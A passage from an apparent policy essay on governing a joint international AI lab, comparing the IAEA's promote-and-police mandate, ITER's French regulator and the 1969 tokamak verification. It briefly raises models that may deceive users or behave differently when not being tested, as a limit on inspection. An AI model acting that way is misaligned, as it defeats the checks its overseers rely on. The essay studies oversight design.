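The last two rows show how gifts can backfire. A gift that helps the laggard catch up makes racing more attractive. A gift that makes research cheaper can have the same effect even if the laggard's chances don't improve, because the laggard then saves less by staying out of the race. A joint lab would therefore have to choose its gifts carefully. A better medical model might be fairly safe to share, but a cheaper training method could undo the agreement it was meant to support.

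The full model shows a similar risk. In Stafford and Trager's numerical case, both states keep the deal when the laggard is two discoveries behind, but the laggard prefers to race when it is only one behind. If the leader shared one extra discovery at a gap of two, the laggard would be close enough to break the agreement. At a gap of three or more, the leader stops sharing because it no longer has much to fear from a race. High stakes can help by making the leader more afraid of a race. When the penalty for losing falls from 4 to 1, the leader refuses to share at any gap.

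Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, identify another danger when the gap between leader and laggard is narrow. In their model, a capable laggard facing a bitter rival gambles on gaining an advantage by cutting corners on safety. Some evidence also suggests that sharing nuclear technology can backfire. Stafford and Trager cite studies finding that states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, although one also found that joining the NPT made a weapons programme less likely.

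Paying the laggard in cash avoids these problems, but the laggard falls further behind while it does no research, so the leader eventually has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this may refuse the deal at the start. Shared technology keeps the laggard strong enough to resume the race, so the leader keeps its promise. Selling access to finished models, as Forethought proposes, would probably work more like cash, because customers would not learn how to build the models themselves.

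Inspection matters because the laggard might accept what the leader shares and secretly continue its research. Stafford and Trager find that the deal can sometimes hold without monitoring, for instance when the breakthrough is far off or accidents would be very harmful. In other cases the leader expects cheating and never agrees to share. Inspectors who could detect secret research would make some of those deals possible. The model doesn't cover who should employ the inspectors, and it has only two players, who can measure each other's discoveries in neat units. Stafford and Trager draw no firm policy conclusions from it.

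### Which arguments need a single organisation?

Law and Ho (2023) address this question directly in *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?*, using the IAEA as their example. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI, cites Law and Ho for two cautions, that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material and that copying any single existing institution would be a mistake. The monitoring problem makes every inspectorate's work harder, but it also strengthens the 1946 view that inspectors must understand the newest work. The warning against copying is a good reason to consider each argument for a dual mandate separately.

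The argument about rivalry depends on states sharing a lab, and the argument about clear violations depends on a ban on large projects elsewhere. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, consider reviving the 1946 idea as an "International Monopoly". They expect it to require less invasive monitoring than verified limits on every country, though it might reduce national sovereignty. But a separate inspectorate could look for forbidden training runs as well as the lab's owner could. A treaty would only have to give the lab its monopoly and the inspectors a right of entry.

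The bargain doesn't require a merger either. Under the NPT, the IAEA carries out inspections, but the states themselves promise to exchange technology. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most major suppliers made their help conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements. An AI treaty could require the lab to serve only states that the inspectorate had cleared. The weak point would be the delay between a bad report and the loss of benefits. A single director could cut off a state's access the same day, while two organisations might argue about the evidence for months. The treaty could shorten this delay by making suspension automatic unless a council voted to lift it.

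Recruitment is a stronger argument for a single organisation, though weaker than the consultants thought. An exciting lab would attract able people to the organisation, but they might all want to work in the lab. The inspection department could then be as dull as the consultants feared an independent agency would be, unless inspectors also did research or staff rotated between the two jobs.

The need to keep up with the technology is the hardest to meet by treaty. The 1946 report called for inspectors who knew as much about an operation as the people running it. An independent inspectorate could have offices inside the joint lab, a right to see the lab's results, and money for its own experiments. It would still miss some of what researchers learn from daily work, such as which promising ideas failed and why.

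This knowledge would mainly help inspectors find projects outside the lab, which was the consultants' aim. They assumed that dangerous work became acceptably safe once it passed from competing nations to an international body, so they gave little thought to inspecting the Authority. Their argument is a reason to place the people who search for hidden AI projects close to the lab's researchers, but not to let the same organisation judge whether the lab is safe.

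## What happened when the IAEA both promoted and policed nuclear technology?

The authority that the 1946 consultants designed was never set up, but a weaker version, the IAEA, started work in 1957. Its duties were to spread nuclear technology and to keep its help out of weapons programmes. It has done both jobs ever since, so its record is evidence of which fears about a dual mandate came true.

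### From Atoms for Peace to the Statute

US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the international agency to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. The Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons, and in *Atoms for Peace*, Eisenhower (1953) expected other countries, possibly all of them, to eventually learn how to make them. He wanted the nuclear powers to give the agency some of their uranium and fissionable material, which can fuel either reactors or bombs. The agency would guard this stockpile, and its experts would use it for farming, medicine and electricity supply.

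Eisenhower offered this as a way around the dispute over inspection that had helped defeat the Baruch Plan. He told the delegates that governments could begin contributing "without the irritations and mutual suspicions" of setting up worldwide inspection.

Most of Eisenhower's plan failed too. David Fischer, who helped negotiate the agency's founding treaty and later worked there for more than twenty years, wrote *Looking back* for its thirtieth anniversary. He wrote that Eisenhower had four main tasks in mind, and that by 1957 none looked likely to happen soon. The most important was to shrink American and Soviet stocks of bomb material until neither country had enough for a surprise knock-out blow. The two countries kept their stocks, and the agency was left mainly with helping others use nuclear technology.

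According to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 81 nations unanimously approved the IAEA's founding treaty, the Statute, in October 1956. Article II requires the agency to try to speed up and expand atomic energy's contribution to "peace, health and prosperity". The agency must also ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance "is not used in such a way as to further any military purpose".

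The IAEA's policing duty was much narrower than its promotional one, covering only help that the agency gave, arranged or supervised. A state that built a reactor alone or with another government's help could invite the agency to inspect it, but the Statute did not require the state to do so. Inspections also started slowly. The agency hired its first inspector two years after its founding and carried out its first inspection in 1962, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors for Peace*, a review of Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the IAEA. The NPT later broadened the policing duty by extending safeguards to all the peaceful nuclear material of its members without nuclear weapons.

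### One director and two budgets

The same people manage the IAEA's promotion and inspection work. The Board of Governors appoints a Director General for four years, with the approval of the full membership, and the Director General runs the whole staff under the Board's control. Inspectors report violations to the Director General, who must pass the reports to the Board. The Board then tells the state to correct the problem and informs the other members and the UN Security Council. If the state doesn't comply, the Board can suspend aid to it. The Statute reserves ten seats on the Board for the members most advanced in nuclear technology, so the countries with the largest nuclear industries help supervise the inspectors.

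Below the Director General, one department runs technical cooperation, which provides equipment, training and expert help, and another runs safeguards. They were separate enough that the Safeguards Department did not begin reviewing technical cooperation projects for weapons risks until 2004. That date comes from *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009), a review of technical cooperation by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.

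Safeguards and technical cooperation are also funded separately, at least on paper. Members must pay for safeguards through the regular budget, while technical cooperation relies mainly on voluntary contributions. But Hibbs (2017), in *Why Does the IAEA Do What It Does?*, explains that states with and without advanced nuclear technology agreed to link the growth of the two budgets, a compromise some participants saw as cynical. Between 1970 and 1994, the annual safeguards budget rose from $1.2 million to about $100 million, and the technical cooperation fund from about $5 million to about $50 million. By 2017, the figures were €135 million and €90 million.

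Promotion did not deprive inspection of money. Relative to the safeguards budget, the aid fund fell from four times the size in 1970 to two-thirds in 2017. But funding for aid and inspection is linked, so governments wanting more inspection have had to pay for more aid as well. Members of a combined AI organisation might strike a similar deal, in which poorer states accept a bigger inspectorate only if they also get more access to the lab's models.

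One large limit of the comparison with AI is that the IAEA promotes nuclear technology but is not a frontier lab. In 2007 it spread $93 million of assistance over 122 countries and territories. Its projects have helped eradicate tsetse flies, control diseases and breed better crops, and Fischer writes that relatively few have involved nuclear power. A joint AI lab would spend billions on a handful of systems, and its director's reputation would depend on them. Cancelling one would therefore hurt that director much more than cancelling a bad project hurts an IAEA director.

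The IAEA's record is therefore better evidence about whether inspectors are lenient with states that their organisation helps than about whether they would be lenient with their organisation's own lab. The Statute does address the second problem by making inspectors responsible for checking that the agency's own operations are safe and that nobody is diverting material from them to military use. But this clause has never been seriously tested, because the agency never became a large operator of nuclear plants.

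### India, Iran and Syria

India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974, using plutonium from the CIRUS research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor, and the United States had supplied its heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium. Two IAEA inspectors were visiting India at the time. According to Reyes (2024), in *Inspectors for Peace by Elisabeth Roehrlich*, one of them, Dimitri Perricos, wondered why so many people at his hotel were smirking until he saw the front pages of the newspapers.

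The IAEA did not supply the Indian reactor and had no right to inspect it, so India is a poor example of the dual mandate's problems, although critics sometimes cite it. The case does show how little inspectors can do when their authority covers only some of the technology in a country. An AI inspectorate would face the same limit if it could check how states used the joint lab's models but not what they had bought from companies or received from allies.

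Iran is a much better example. In September 2005 the Board found that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations. The following year Iran asked the agency for help with a heavy-water reactor near Arak, under the harmless title "Strengthening Safety Capabilities for the Construction of a Research Reactor". Iran said the reactor would make medical isotopes, but this type can also produce plutonium for weapons. The agency's permanent staff, the Secretariat, approved the request for funding, and the Board turned it down only because the United States and other governments objected.

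Iran's other projects continued until February 2007, about 17 months after the Board's finding, when the agency restricted them following a Security Council resolution. Three of the projects supported Iran's nuclear power plant at Bushehr, and GAO reports that the US State Department thought responsible supplier countries would have refused to sell Iran the same technology directly. The aid programme had become a way around export controls that the agency's leading members applied.

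Having a single director did not help the agency quickly cut off a cheating state's benefits, because the Director General had no power to do so. Agency officials told GAO that the Secretariat could not restrict a country's aid even after the Board had found a violation, because the Statute forbids making aid subject to political conditions that are incompatible with the Statute's terms. The Board could suspend aid, but only if its members agreed. A joint AI lab with the same rules might keep training a state's engineers for more than a year after inspectors had caught that state hiding a data centre.

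In 2008 the IAEA was investigating claims that Syria had secretly built a nuclear reactor, while also considering Syria's request for a feasibility study for a nuclear power plant. The Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, said it would be inappropriate to block the study before the agency had verified the claims. The United States and several other countries replied that approval would be "wholly inappropriate" while Syria was not fully cooperating with investigators. The Board approved the study that November. The United States did not try to stop it, having received assurances that the agency would monitor the project closely and make sure Syria used any equipment only for its stated purpose.

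ElBaradei's argument was reasonable, because if an unproven accusation were enough to stop aid, any government could harm a rival by making one. But Syria could keep its aid while delaying the investigation, so it had little to lose by not cooperating. An AI treaty could avoid both problems by pausing only sensitive help during an investigation, for a limited time, and extending the pause if the state refused to let inspectors in.

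### What the American auditors found

GAO reviewed the whole programme and found that from 1997 to 2007 the agency gave $55.7 million, through 111 projects, to four countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism. When GAO asked about this, the head of technical cooperation said that "there are no good countries and there are no bad countries" in the programme. She thought involving as many countries as possible was more important than excluding some for political reasons.

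GAO also compared aid with each recipient's acceptance of inspection. A comprehensive safeguards agreement commits a state to declare its nuclear material and activities so that the agency can verify them. An additional protocol gives inspectors more information and wider access, which helps them look for undeclared activities. Some recipients appear in more than one row of this table.

| Recipients | Period | Technical cooperation |
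|---|---|---|
| Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria | 1997–2007 | $55.7 million |
| India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT | 1997–2007 | $24.6 million |
| 17 states and territories without a comprehensive safeguards agreement | 2007 | $6.7 million, or 7% of that year's total |
| 62 states and territories without an additional protocol | 2007 | $43.2 million, or 46% of that year's total |

The 17 recipients without safeguards agreements are more awkward for the agency than the four alleged sponsors of terrorism, although the figure for those four attracts the most attention. The list of sponsors was American, and the other members had never agreed to follow it. Thirteen of the 17 belonged to the NPT, which gave them 18 months to conclude an agreement, and most of the thirteen had been members for over ten years. Supporters of a dual mandate expect benefits to give states a reason to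 accept inspection, but these states were getting the benefits without it. Many were poor countries, such as Chad, Benin and Sierra Leone, that received a few hundred thousand dollars each, so the immediate danger was probably small.

The auditors then examined how well the United States, which paid about a quarter of the programme's budget, could check projects before the Board voted on them. Specialists at the Department of Energy and its national laboratories reviewed 1,565 proposals between 1998 and 2006. For 1,519 of them, or 97%, they had only the title, which can reveal little about a project, as the Arak request shows.

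The specialists flagged 43 proposals as possible proliferation risks or as needing more information. The agency approved at least 34 of these and did not approve four, including Arak. GAO did not determine what happened to the other five. When GAO asked the State Department what it had done about the warnings, the department could produce records only for Arak. The department's office for IAEA and NPT matters had shrunk from 14 full-time posts to five after a reorganisation in 2005.

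The 34 projects the agency approved were not necessarily dangerous. Reviewers who see only titles will flag some harmless proposals and miss some risky ones, and GAO did not show that any project had contributed to a weapon. The State Department made this point in its reply and added that the agency had adequate safeguards of its own. GAO answered that nobody could be sure of that, because the agency had refused to share the results of its Safeguards Department's reviews. GAO's 1997 review had found that the vast majority of projects did not transfer sensitive materials or technology.

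Training was harder to track than equipment. The agency was giving about 1,600 people a year fellowships to study nuclear subjects abroad, but it did not systematically check afterwards whether they still lived in their home countries or still worked on peaceful programmes. Inspectors can put a seal on a machine and check it later, but they can't do that with what a scientist has learned. A joint AI lab would have this problem on a larger scale, since much of what it could teach visiting researchers would be methods.

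### Does peaceful help lead to weapons?

Political scientists have compared large numbers of countries to try to find out whether peaceful nuclear assistance makes weapons programmes more likely, since a few alarming requests can't show this. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Statistical tests and case studies both indicated that countries receiving help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building the bomb, especially if they also faced security threats.

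Less obviously sensitive help, such as training scientists and supplying research or power reactors, also raised the likelihood of proliferation, and Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist. A plausible explanation, which Energy Department and laboratory officials gave GAO, is that someone who has learned to handle radioactive materials or use the instruments that control a reactor already has some of the basic skills a weapons programme needs.

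Fuhrmann studied deals between governments, so his results apply only indirectly to the IAEA. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, 2014) examined the agency's own programme and found that states receiving technical cooperation related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to dealing with spent fuel, were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This makes it harder to blame the whole pattern on governments that supplied nuclear technology carelessly.

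In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller found, more reassuringly, that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely than others to seek or acquire weapons. He argued that an energy programme makes a secret weapons project easier for outsiders to notice and gives the country more to lose from sanctions.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Miller examined energy programmes, while the other studies examined assistance, which many countries receive without ever building a power plant. Assistance could teach a government skills useful for building weapons, while dependence on foreign fuel and equipment could discourage it from using them that way. So few countries have tried to build the bomb that a handful of cases can change the result of any of these studies, and even a doubled risk may remain low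 for any one country.

Selection effects could explain some of the link between nuclear assistance and weapons, because countries don't receive assistance at random. In a separate study of suppliers' motives, Fuhrmann found that suppliers help their allies, the enemies of their enemies and, if they are democracies, other democracies. A country surrounded by enemies may attract help from a powerful friend and want the bomb for the same reason.

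A made-up example shows how this can mislead. Suppose there are 100 countries, and 20 of them face a serious military threat. Of the threatened countries, 20% start a weapons programme, compared with 5% of the others. Help doesn't change either rate. Suppliers help 15 of the threatened countries and 20 of the others.

| Countries | Threatened | Not threatened | Weapons programmes | Share with a programme |
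|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 that receive help | 15 | 20 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 11% |
| 65 that receive none | 5 | 60 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 6% |

Countries that received nuclear assistance look almost twice as likely to start a weapons programme, even though the assistance had no effect. Researchers can correct for threats they can measure, such as recent wars with a neighbour, but not easily for a government's secret wish for a bomb, which might also lead it to ask for reactors and training. The choice of recipients can also hide a real effect. If suppliers mostly help allies they have promised to defend, those allies have less need for weapons of their own, and assistance will look safer than it is.

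If help causes weapons programmes, a joint AI lab should limit what it teaches. If instead countries that already want weapons are more likely to seek help, inspectors should see their requests, because the requests are useful evidence. For example, a government that had shown little interest in medical or scientific uses of AI, and then asked only for ways to train large models on fewer chips, would deserve a closer look.

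### The defence of the dual mandate

The best historical defence of combining the two roles is that promotion brought in states that the agency could later inspect. In the early years, states joined the IAEA to get nuclear technology, and hardly any joined because they wanted inspectors. Roehrlich makes this argument in the history that Rentetzi, Buns and colleagues (2024) discuss in *Roundtable Review 15-24*. She calls technical assistance the agency's "selling point" and argues that it attracted a large and varied membership, to which safeguards could later spread. It also allowed scientists from hostile countries to work together during crises.

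Hibbs agrees that technical cooperation is the main reason why most states belong to the agency. But in the roundtable on Roehrlich's account, Akira Kurosaki questioned how much the agency's leaders had worried about its survival, and Melina Antonia Buns wanted more about the nuclear industry and other international organisations. The attraction of aid is also hard to separate from the effect of the NPT, which made safeguards a legal obligation for most states. Aid is probably most useful for explaining why countries joined in the decade before the treaty.

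The IAEA's record in Iraq can be read as evidence for or against the view that promoting nuclear technology weakened its policing. In 1991 Iraq was found to have run a secret nuclear weapons programme despite its safeguards agreement. Member states responded by strengthening safeguards, and some of the new measures were soon tested in North Korea, the second country the agency found violating an NPT safeguards agreement. If promotional work had made the IAEA lenient, it might have resisted these reforms, but it did not. However, its inspectors had missed Iraq's programme, and the rules changed only after the scandal.

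Fischer sees a wider pattern in which governments with advanced industries kept the agency at a distance when nuclear energy was doing well and let it do more when something went badly wrong. This suggests that powerful members restrained the inspectors at least as much as the promotional department did. Separating an AI inspectorate from the joint lab would not solve this problem, because the inspectorate would still depend on powerful members.

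The agency had the same dual mandate in reactor safety as in safeguards, but much weaker legal powers. According to Hibbs, its founders expected it to inspect nuclear installations for safety as well as for diversion. No treaty required states to accept safety inspections, and the agency gave up the idea in the 1970s. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the Secretariat proposed that states formally commit to hosting safety reviews, but powerful states defeated the proposal. Safeguards survived inside the same organisation because they rest on treaties that oblige states to comply and give inspectors considerable autonomy.

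That comparison should worry anyone designing an AI inspectorate. Checking whether a model is likely to deceive its users, or whether a lab has tested it properly, is more like a safety inspection than like counting uranium. If governments wrote firm rules about chips but only advice about testing, the inspectorate could end up enforcing hardware rules while only offering help with safety, whether or not it was housed with a joint lab.

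The IAEA has also tightened its aid programme. In 1979 the Board began to require recipients to sign agreements that their projects were peaceful, and a few states refused on principle and gave up future aid. The agency also doesn't always push nuclear power on countries that aren't ready for it. Hibbs attended a four-day IAEA seminar for newcomers in 2006, where the head of an East African delegation arrived planning to have a nuclear power plant in ten years and left thinking it would take thirty.

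### Promotion and inspection in recent years

The agency has since become a more visible advocate of nuclear power. Yukiya Amano, Director General until 2019, changed its motto to "Atoms for Peace and Development" and increased its support for countries considering their first reactors. His successor, Rafael Grossi, began attending UN climate talks, although people had warned him that nuclear advocates were unwelcome there. *IAEA's presence is expanding, says Grossi* (World Nuclear News, 2021) reports that he insisted to an industry forum that "we are not selling anything" and described the agency as a consultant that countries ask for options and evaluations.

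In March 2024 the IAEA and the Belgian government hosted a nuclear energy summit in Brussels, a few months after 22 countries pledged to triple the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. Linda Pentz Gunter, who runs the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, attacked the summit in CounterPunch's *The IAEA Cannot Both Police Proliferation and Promote Nuclear Power*. She argues that civil nuclear programmes give states the materials, knowledge and staff to make weapons, so the agency undermines its own inspectors whenever it promotes these programmes.

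Her article also contains evidence that promotion had not silenced the agency. A month before the summit, Grossi warned publicly that Iran seemed to have enriched uranium well beyond what commercial power required. Promotion could still affect less visible choices, such as which sites to visit first or how long to wait before reporting a problem, and public warnings don't show whether it does.

The agency's reputation as an inspector faced a harsher test in 2025, when Iran came under attack. During the attack, Brundage, an AI policy researcher who says he is not a nuclear expert, wrote in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that nobody seriously doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran. If he is right, almost seventy years of promoting nuclear power had not destroyed the agency's credibility, though credible findings did not prevent a war.

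Brundage adds that people disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which inspections could not easily settle. Large-scale enrichment is easier to verify than a decision. He expects a similar problem in AI. Inspectors could probably keep track of the ten largest data centres, and he thinks chip supply chains are easier to monitor than nuclear ones. But inspectors would find it much harder to learn whether a company had switched off an important safety feature because it was slowing the automation of AI research.

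The IAEA's good reputation may not fully carry over to AI, because AI inspectors would more often have to report judgements. An IAEA inspector who reports a quantity of enriched uranium can point to a measurement, so it matters little who else the agency is helping. An AI inspector might have to report that a lab had not tested a model thoroughly enough. The lab could dispute this, and other governments would have more reason to ask whether she would have said the same about a lab run by her own organisation.

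## What do fusion collaborations show about inspecting a joint lab?

ITER's record can show how a multinational lab behaves when an outside inspector tells it to stop. The IAEA's can't, because the IAEA never ran a large laboratory. ITER's seven members include the United States, China and Russia, but it needs a French regulator's permission to take certain steps in building its reactor, and the regulator refused permission in January 2022.

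ITER will heat deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen, in a doughnut-shaped chamber until their nuclei fuse. This kind of machine is called a tokamak. It can't have a runaway chain reaction, but tritium is radioactive, and the neutrons that fusion releases make the surrounding metal radioactive too. ITER therefore counts as a nuclear installation under French law.

### An international lab under French law

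The members signed the ITER Agreement in November 2006. The treaty, printed with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), bars staff from taking instructions from any government and gives the organisation and its staff the immunities they need for their work. But Article 14 requires ITER to obey French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing, health, the environment and security, and Article 12 adds that immunity does not reduce this duty.

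All seven ITER members sit on its Council, but Council decisions on matters under Article 14 need the consent of Euratom, the European atomic energy community, which represents the EU in the project. On those matters, the other six members can't outvote the region that an accident would hurt most.

ITER has a duty to obey the law, but a French court might find it difficult to punish the organisation for breaking it, since only a unanimous Council can waive ITER's own immunity. A regulator that issues permits has less need of a court, because ITER can't lawfully go ahead without the permit.

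ITER's members also have their own check on the project. Every two years the Council appoints an independent assessor, who has full access to staff and records. But the assessor examines management, not nuclear safety, and must work within limits that the Council sets. The assessor also reports only to the Council, whereas the French regulator publishes its inspection letters.

ITER's members share intellectual property on generous terms. When a member or the ITER Organization invents something during the project, the other members get a free licence to use it in publicly funded fusion research. The owner can charge for commercial fusion use, but must offer members terms at least as good as it offers anyone else. Suppliers keep the technology they already owned. If a supplier builds a trade secret into a component, ITER must be able to use that secret to operate and repair the machine and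 to meet regulators' safety and quality requirements. ITER must keep the secret confidential and pay for any damage caused by misusing it.

A joint AI lab would need a similar clause for its suppliers. Without one, a company that provided the lab's chips or training software could refuse to explain a fault to inspectors because the explanation was commercially sensitive.

Under Article 20 of the ITER Agreement, members may use what they get from the project only for peaceful purposes and may not pass it to anyone else for weapons. They may use technology they developed independently as they like, and nobody has to hand over anything that national export controls forbid. The Council sets a policy, members consult one another, and their duties under other non-proliferation treaties continue, but the article does not appoint an inspector. ITER's members accepted an outside inspector for the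 safety of the machine but largely trusted one another on how they would use the knowledge.

### The refusal of 2022

France's nuclear safety authority, ASN, approved ITER's design in 2012. A year later it set a hold point, a stage that the builder may not pass without the regulator's agreement. ITER could not begin assembling the tokamak inside its outer casing until it had shown that the building could support the machine and that people nearby would be safe from radiation. In practice, this meant ITER could not weld together the first two sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will contain the fuel, which it regarded as an irreversible step.

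ITER asked for permission in February 2021. In its letter of 25 January 2022, ASN (2022) refused and listed its reasons:

- ITER expected the machine to produce more neutrons over its life than the design allowed for.
- Its radiation maps did not show that it could keep exposure under control, partly because they did not properly account for materials becoming more radioactive over time.
- It had not finished designing the radiation shielding.
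- It was very unsure how much radioactive material an accident could set loose.
- Its model of the building left out recent changes in weight and known defects, including places where the concrete base had separated from its earthquake bearings.
- The model also left out some extreme events, such as the most severe earthquake that ITER had to consider.
- The first two vessel sections had the wrong dimensions, so the planned methods of welding them and checking the welds might not work.

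Several of these problems made one another worse. More shielding would protect workers but add weight to a base whose strength ITER had not yet demonstrated. ASN had let ITER pour the concrete in 2014 on condition that it prove the loads were acceptable before installing the equipment. ASN now asked for a thorough review of the whole design, preferably with help from outside the project, and told ITER not to make any changes to the faulty sections that would be hard to undo.

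ITER's public response was calmer. In *The next step in ITER licensing*, Perrier (2022), who heads ITER's safety and quality department, described hold points as a customary part of nuclear regulation. Perrier wrote that ASN had "requested some further clarifications", although ASN's recommendation to review the whole design asked for much more than that. Perrier expected to provide the main answers by the middle of the year and reported no effect on the schedule so far, which was true at the time because the second section would not be ready for months.

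The project then also found cracks in the pipes that cool the thermal shields, which are silver-coated panels that keep heat away from the magnets. The shields have about 23 kilometres of this piping, according to Nuclear News' *Stress corrosion cracking and welding nonconformities are behind ITER's fresh delays* (2022). ITER had hoped to repair the vessel section already in the assembly pit without moving it. But World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak* quoted director-general Pietro Barabaschi as saying that the pipes left "no other solution but to remove it".

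That discovery makes the regulator's caution look better. If ITER had welded the first two sections together, removing one to replace its pipes would have been much harder. The benefit was partly luck, because ASN's letter didn't mention the pipes and ITER might not have been ready to weld before it found the cracks. Still, a hold before an irreversible step can also protect against faults that nobody has found yet.

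### Cost, delay and the position in 2026

Under the old schedule, ITER was to produce its first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion happens, in December 2025 and use deuterium and tritium together in 2035. Nuclear Engineering International reports that under the plan announced in June 2024, ITER aims for fusion with deuterium alone in 2035.

Estimates of ITER's cost vary widely. In the French Assemblée nationale, an amendment by critics of the project put the cost at €25 billion, up from an original estimate of €6.6 billion. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) cites €22 billion. Yet *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (Feore, 2026) reports that the European Court of Auditors put Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion, an increase of €4.2 billion. The estimates probably count different things,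 since members supply many of the parts themselves instead of paying cash.

The regulator was not responsible for all of this delay and expense. The pandemic had already slowed the work, and the cracked pipes and misshapen sections would have needed repair under any regulator. Physics Today's *Further delays at ITER are certain, but their duration isn't clear* reported that the sections were damaged on their way from South Korea. The ITER Organization's *Rapport d'information 2025 sur la sûreté nucléaire et radioprotection du site ITER* (2026) instead attributes the problem to distortion from welding together each section's four segments.

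ITER restarted assembly in September 2024. *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development* (Barabaschi, 2025) lists reforms that made this possible, including renewed trust with the regulator, a reorganisation and changes to major contracts. ITER also stopped trying to prove in advance that the machine would be safe for its whole life. Under the new plan, it would make the safety case in stages, using what it learned from running on hydrogen and deuterium before moving on to tritium.

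Developers could use a staged safety case for AI too, by studying one model thoroughly before training a more powerful one. But with each completed stage, the lab's owners would lose more by stopping. By the time evidence of a serious problem appeared, they might have spent too much to accept it easily.

In April 2026 ASNR, the authority formed when ASN merged with its technical institute, granted ITER an exemption it had wanted for years. The ITER Organization's *Key ruling on ITER vessel strengthens fit-for-purpose fusion regulatory approach* (2026) explains that the vacuum vessel no longer falls under rules on pressure equipment. Those rules suit fission reactors, where pressure is the main load, but the main forces on ITER's vessel are electromagnetic. The vessel remains under nuclear safety oversight. The engineering reason for the exemption is public and sensible, though a sceptic might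 suspect leniency because ITER's Council expects the ruling to save time and money.

By late November 2026 ITER had lowered seven of the nine sections into the pit, about six months ahead of the new schedule. The last two should follow by spring or early summer 2027, and then the crew has to align and weld all nine. ASNR said in its report on 2025 that assembling the vessel still required its authorisation, which ITER planned to apply for in 2026. So the fact that ITER is placing the sections doesn't mean it has satisfied all the objections of 2022.

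### Why the regulator could refuse

ASN's strongest advantage was that it didn't have to persuade anyone to act. Its 2013 decision had already forbidden assembly at ITER unless ASN agreed to lift the ban, so delay kept the work on hold. At the IAEA, delay helps a government that wants to protect a violator, because the Board has to act before any penalty follows.

ITER's members also had no direct control over the regulator, ASN. The ITER Council doesn't appoint ASN's leaders or set its budget. France has an interest in the project's success, but ASN is legally separate from the ministries that support ITER. ASN had its own experts at the technical institute, who could examine ITER's calculations and judge whether the engineers were right.

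Two sets of findings from 2025 show the value of an outside inspector. ITER's own inspectors are independent of the design and construction teams and work on behalf of the director-general. That year they examined teams on the site and suppliers in Italy, India and the United States, and inspected a Russian supplier remotely. They found that the project handled safety requirements satisfactorily overall but needed better records and better plans for supervising contractors.

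ASNR made five inspections in the same year and was harsher. It found that ITER had not finished reorganising its safety teams, needed to handle faults better, and was not paying enough attention to the effects of its many design changes. The comparison is rough because ASNR and the internal inspectors looked at partly different things. Internal inspection is still useful, since the inspectors visit factories abroad and ITER itself spotted a suspected fraud in the manufacture of some safety-related supports. But ITER's members would have received a more comforting account if they had relied on internal inspectors alone.

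A joint AI lab would be harder for one country to regulate than ITER, which can't move its tokamak abroad to avoid a French decision. A lab with data centres in several countries might move a training run from one to another within days, and the first country's regulator would then have little power over it.

### CERN writes its own rules

CERN has a looser arrangement. Its site crosses the border between Switzerland and France, and applying two sets of national safety rules to one tunnel would be awkward. As an intergovernmental organisation, CERN can write its own safety rules, and it has its own staff to enforce them. It deals with its host states by agreement. Under an agreement the three parties signed in 2010, French and Swiss authorities jointly review radiation protection at CERN and make joint visits.

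This works reasonably well for CERN because its interests are close to those of its neighbours. Most of the radiation stops when the operators turn off the beam, and CERN holds no large stock of tritium. Safety also usually helps productivity, since an accident can close the accelerator for a year. At an AI lab, the two could conflict more sharply, because the most useful model the lab had built might also be the most dangerous.

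The founders of a joint AI lab would probably prefer CERN's arrangement. They could promise high standards, publish a safety policy and invite governments to visit. ITER's experience is a reason to ask for more than that. ITER was confident enough in its design to request permission for an irreversible step, and ASN found seven reasons to refuse.

### When rivals checked the Soviet tokamak

Fusion scientists have also checked one another's work across a much deeper political divide. At an IAEA conference in Novosibirsk in 1968, Soviet physicists led by Lev Artsimovich announced that their T-3 tokamak had reached temperatures of around ten million degrees, far hotter than Western machines had achieved. Many Western physicists doubted the result because the Soviet team had measured the temperature indirectly, and a small number of unusually fast electrons could have misled them.

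Artsimovich invited a British team to measure the plasma's temperature. In 1969 scientists from the Culham laboratory brought several tonnes of their own equipment to Moscow. They fired a laser through the plasma and recorded the light that its electrons scattered. Fast electrons change the wavelength of the light more than slow ones do, so the spread of wavelengths gave the temperature directly. *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (Peacock, Robinson and colleagues, 1969) confirmed the Soviet claim. The British scientists wrote the paper with a Soviet colleague.

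The visit succeeded because the visitors used their own instruments and the hosts wanted them to. Artsimovich had a true and impressive result that his rivals wouldn't believe. A joint AI lab that claimed to have made a model more reliable could similarly let sceptical foreign researchers bring their own tests. An inspector looking for a violation can't expect the same cooperation. Test results are also less conclusive than a temperature measurement, since a model may behave differently when it isn't being tested.

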